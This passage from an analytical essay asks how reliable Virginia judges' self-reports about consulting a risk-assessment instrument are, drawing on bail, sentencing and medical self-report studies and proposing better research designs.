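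Ebbesen and Konecni (1975), in *Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts*, used a related method with judges who set bail in San Diego. A college student gave each of 18 judges eight invented robbery cases and asked what bail they would set. The cases varied in the defendant's criminal record, his ties to the area, and the bail the district attorney and defense lawyer recommended. Local ties mattered most, then the district attorney's recommendation, then the record. The defense lawyer's recommendation had no detectable effect. An extra $1,000 in the district attorney's recommendation raised bail by only about $220.

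Observers then recorded 106 real bail decisions by five of the same judges. The lawyers' recommendations predicted bail well, and the district attorney's was by far the better predictor. Once the researchers took both recommendations into account, neither the defendant's local ties nor criminal record improved the prediction. The seriousness of the crime improved it slightly, but only after they left out four murder cases.

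In the hypothetical cases, the judges set higher bail for defendants with weak local ties, as they should under the theory of bail. Ebbesen and Konecni suspected that some had tried to look unbiased because they knew a student was studying them. A survey about an official risk instrument could have the same effect. But these judges decided hypothetical cases rather than describing their own habits, so the study tests vignettes more directly than self-reports.

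The court results don't prove that judges simply deferred to prosecutors either. The district attorneys' recommendations mostly reflected the seriousness of the crime, so a judge who cared about seriousness would often have reached a similar figure without the recommendation. A district attorney who knew a judge well might also have asked for the amount that judge usually set. About 35 percent of the hearings also left out some major piece of information, so the judges had less to weigh than they had on paper.

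In a later project on sentencing in the same county, Konecni and Ebbesen (1982) did ask judges directly. For *Analysis of the Sentencing System*, they interviewed eight judges, surveyed judges by questionnaire, had them rate the importance of various factors, and ran three simulations. Each method gave a different result, though some of the disagreement could come from small groups and different participants. The disagreement is still a reason for caution about the Virginia question on reliance, since the 54 percent who chose "both equally" might have answered differently on a scale from 0 to 100.

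The San Diego researchers also observed sentencing hearings and coded the court files. *Process of Sentencing Adult Felons* (Ebbesen and Konecni, 1981) lists the sources a judge could draw on: agreements the lawyers made before the plea, the offender's file and probation report, and the hearing. In the model that best described the results, the probation officer's recommendation depended on the seriousness of the crime, the criminal record, and whether the defendant was in jail or on bail. The recommendation was the only factor in the model that directly influenced the sentence.

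In *Criticisms of the Criminal Justice System*, Ebbesen and Konecni (1985) concluded from a wider range of evidence that people who decide bail, sentences and plea bargains often don't follow the policies they think they follow. They added that the policies these people do follow are usually simple and involve only a few factors.

The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reached a similar view of bail decisions in two courts. In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), she found that a simple rule predicted the decisions better than a more complex model based on the principles of due process. She wrote that judges were "passing the buck" by relying on what the police, the prosecution and the previous court had decided. Those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case.

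A rule can predict a judge's decisions without being the rule the judge uses. A judge might consider every fact in the file and still agree with the prosecutor in most cases. Dhami's thesis on English magistrates, *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, measured separately which facts magistrates used and how important they said those facts were. Researchers need both measures to tell whether a person's explanation is wrong or just more elaborate than the pattern of decisions.

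Sometimes judges explain their sentences accurately, even when the records seem to suggest otherwise. In a 1994 master's thesis from Iowa, Zielke found that sentences were in line with probation officers' recommendations, while the judges, prosecutors and probation officers he questioned were influenced most by criminal history and the seriousness of the offense. A probation officer's recommendation is likely to reflect those same facts, so a judge who weighs them may agree with the officer without deferring to him.

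All this research is decades old, and none of the judges studied used the NVRA. But it suggests a gap in the Virginia questionnaire. Its fixed answers let judges name the score or their experience as a guide to risk, but not a prosecutor's or probation officer's view. If those views guide some judges, both answers would overstate how much they assess risk on their own.

### Doctors who overrate themselves

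There is more data from medicine, because treatment leaves records that researchers can compare with what doctors say they do. For *Evidence of self-report bias in assessing adherence to guidelines* (1999), Adams, Soumerai and colleagues searched for studies published between 1980 and 1996. They found 326 on whether clinicians followed guidelines, but only ten that gave comparable figures from both self-reports and a more objective source, such as medical records or visits by actors posing as patients.

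These ten studies allowed 37 comparisons between self-reported and measured adherence. The self-reported figure was higher in 32 of them, and the median overstatement was 27 percentage points. With an error of that size, doctors who claimed to give a recommended test to 80 percent of eligible patients would really give it to 53 percent.

Adams and colleagues thought the wish to give an approved answer was a likely cause of overstatement. Forgetting and misjudging should produce errors in both directions, but nearly all of these errors were overstatements. Two of the five exceptions came from general practitioners who seemed not to know the guidelines and so had no approved answer to give. If judges behave similarly, overstatement would be more common among the four in five who know the NVRA than among the rest. Memory errors could still contribute, since people sometimes recall an event as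 more recent than it was and so count it twice or in the wrong period.

Part of the 27 points may reflect poor records. If a doctor examines a patient but doesn't write it down, the records make it look as if she skipped the examination. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues, 2009) avoided this problem by including only studies that observed clinicians directly, through recordings, trained observers or actors. It found 15 reports from 11 studies and called the evidence on self-reports inconclusive. Only four of the reports used suitable statistics.

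One of their objections is that correlation can't detect uniform exaggeration. If every doctor claimed exactly 27 points more than he delivered, the correlation between claims and practice would be perfect. A group's average claim can also be nearly right when the individual claims are useless, so researchers have to check both the correlation and the average.

*Clinician Awareness of Adherence to Hypertension Guidelines* compares clinicians' answers with their own patients' records. The researchers surveyed 139 primary care clinicians at three medical centers for American veterans, and 86 replied. Those clinicians believed that 75 percent of their patients with high blood pressure were on medication that fit the guidelines, but the true share was 67 percent. They also believed that 68 percent had their blood pressure under control, but only 43 percent did.

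The average claim about medication was only 8 points too high, but individual clinicians' claims were a poor guide to what they prescribed. The correlation between claimed and actual prescribing was 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With a sample of 86 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.4. If judges are similar, Virginia's 67 percent could be about right for the group, but the survey would still be a poor way to identify which judges consult the score.

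The study also reports that the clinicians with the lowest adherence were the most likely to overestimate it. Some of this follows from the low correlation. If everyone claims near-average adherence, whatever they do, those who adhere least will overstate it most. This pattern alone doesn't show that poor performers are especially vain.

Subtracting the doctors' 27 points from the judges' 67 percent would give 40 percent, the figure in the bottom row of the earlier table. This illustrates how wrong the judges' claims could be, but it is a poor estimate. Four of the ten studies that Adams and colleagues used relied on face-to-face interviews, which may encourage socially approved answers more than an anonymous mailed questionnaire does. Judges also receive the NVRA recommendation on the cover page, while doctors have to remember to order a test.

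Doctors and judges may also have different ideas of a good answer. A doctor who ignores a guideline usually needs an excuse, but many judges take pride in deciding independently. Judges might overstate how often they look at the score, because reviewing the forms is part of the job, and also overstate how much they rely on experience, because they think a good judge does. The medical research therefore supports treating the figures for how often judges consult the score as somewhat too high, but it doesn't show whether the reliance figures are too high or too low.

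### Why Virginia's data can't settle it

Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can compare each Virginia judge's answers with that judge's records, as the hypertension researchers did for clinicians. Asking for each judge's circuit would have helped only by making the judges easier to identify, since the 85 replies average fewer than three per circuit.

The detailed records also cover an earlier period than the survey. They end in June 2016, and the survey began in November 2017. Some judges probably retired or changed their habits in between, and new ones took office. The records also include sentences by judges who didn't answer the survey.

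Even if judges' reports were matched to the records by name and date, the main problem would remain, because the records show the sentences but not whether the judge looked at the score. A judge who claims to consult the score in every case but follows only 7 percent of low-risk recommendations might be exaggerating, or might read every form and disagree with nearly all of those recommendations.

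### What only the judges can report

Surveys can suggest reasons for decisions that sentencing records don't explain. The records show that judges did not give 1,963 low-risk defendants an alternative sentence in 2016. When surveyed, judges gave possible reasons, such as a lack of treatment programs, and some did not say they were familiar with the instrument. No analysis of sentences could have distinguished those judges from colleagues who understood the NVRA and rejected it.

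Admissions of this kind are more credible than claims that flatter the judge, because a judge gains little by telling researchers that she never looks at a state form. If judges tend to overstate how often they consult the NVRA, the 13 of 84 respondents who said they rarely or never do are probably close to a minimum. A few may have exaggerated their indifference to make a point, as the judge who mentioned psychics perhaps did.

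The reasons judges give deserve less trust. *Quality of care of Egyptian asthmatic children* relies on doctors' own accounts of why they don't follow asthma guidelines, and it assumes that self-report bias affects all the reported obstacles equally. If so, the obstacles would still be ranked correctly even if every figure were too high. That assumption could easily fail for judges. Blaming a county budget for a prison sentence is more comfortable than admitting to not having read the form, so judges may overstate how much missing programs matter. A survey that draws attention to a treatment shortage is still useful, because anyone can then check the waiting lists.

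### How to find out

The most direct improvement would be to link judges' answers to their sentences confidentially. An outside university could give each judge a code, receive the sentencing data from the Commission, and publish only group results. Judges would need a firm promise that legislators, who decide whether to reappoint them, could never see individual answers. Some would still reply more cautiously or not at all. Sending a fully anonymous version of the survey to a random half of the judges would show how much linking changes the answers.

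Researchers should then compare how much more often each judge gives alternatives to low-risk defendants than to higher-risk ones. If the score causes this whole gap and judges describe their habits accurately, the gap should be about 27 percentage points for judges who always or almost always consult the score and about 1 point for those who rarely or never do. If the score has no effect, the gap should be about 19 points for both groups.

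For a judge with 34 low-risk and 40 higher-risk defendants, the gap between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 21 points, too wide to draw conclusions about any one judge. Comparing the average gap among the 39 judges who consult the form most with the average among the 13 who consult it least would reduce the margin to about 7 points, or somewhat more because judges differ for other reasons. Even then, a difference would not prove that consulting the form caused it, because judges who believe in sentencing by risk may both read the form more often and distinguish more sharply between low-risk and higher-risk defendants without it.

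It would also help to ask judges about the last eligible person they sentenced, preferably within a day or two of the sentencing, instead of what they usually do. The researchers should choose the case by a fixed rule, because a judge who could choose might pick one in which she had studied the worksheet. *Comparing Resident Self-Report to Chart Audits for Quality Improvement Projects* raises a similar concern about a program in which trainee doctors chose which patients to report on and might have picked those who had received the best care.

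One question could ask whether the low-risk box was ticked, which the Commission could check. Judges who didn't know would guess correctly about half the time, so the share who knew can be estimated:

share who knew = 2 × (share correct) − 1

If 80 percent answered correctly, about 60 percent would have known the answer rather than guessed. Some of those would have worked it out from the defendant's age and record without seeing the box, so 60 percent is better read as an upper limit on how many had noticed the box.

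A survey can also test honesty by asking about something that doesn't exist. The asthma questionnaire included invented guideline components, and few doctors claimed to know them. Virginia's researchers could ask judges how often they consider the employment line, which the state removed from the form in 2013. A judge who claims to consider it in every case either isn't reading the current form or is remembering the old one.

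If courts delivered the guidelines packet electronically, computer logs could record whether a judge opened the NVRA worksheet and for how long, without relying on the judge's own account. The logs could not show whether the judge understood the worksheet, and they would miss judges who read a printed copy or relied on a clerk's summary. Judges who knew about the logs might also open the worksheet more often. But even imperfect logs would help test what judges report. If a judge claimed to study every worksheet but opened only one in ten, a generous reading of "consider" would not explain the difference.

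A court system would have to randomly vary what judges see to find influence that they don't notice. Hiding the recommendation from judges in some low-risk cases would be hard to defend, since those defendants could miss out on a lighter sentence. A milder experiment could show every judge the recommendation and add the reconviction rate for that risk group to half of the cover pages. If judges follow the recommendation 49 percent of the time without the added figure, detecting a 5-point rise would take about 3,100 low-risk cases, or roughly a year and a half of Virginia's caseload. Judges might remember the figure from one case to the next, so assigning whole courthouses to each version would be safer, although it would take more cases.

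After each sentencing, the researchers could ask the judge whether the reconviction rate had mattered. If sentences became lighter but judges said the rate had made no difference, it would have influenced them without their noticing. If sentences stayed the same and the logs showed that judges had opened the worksheet, it would be more likely that they had considered the score and disagreed with it, and it would be worth asking them why.
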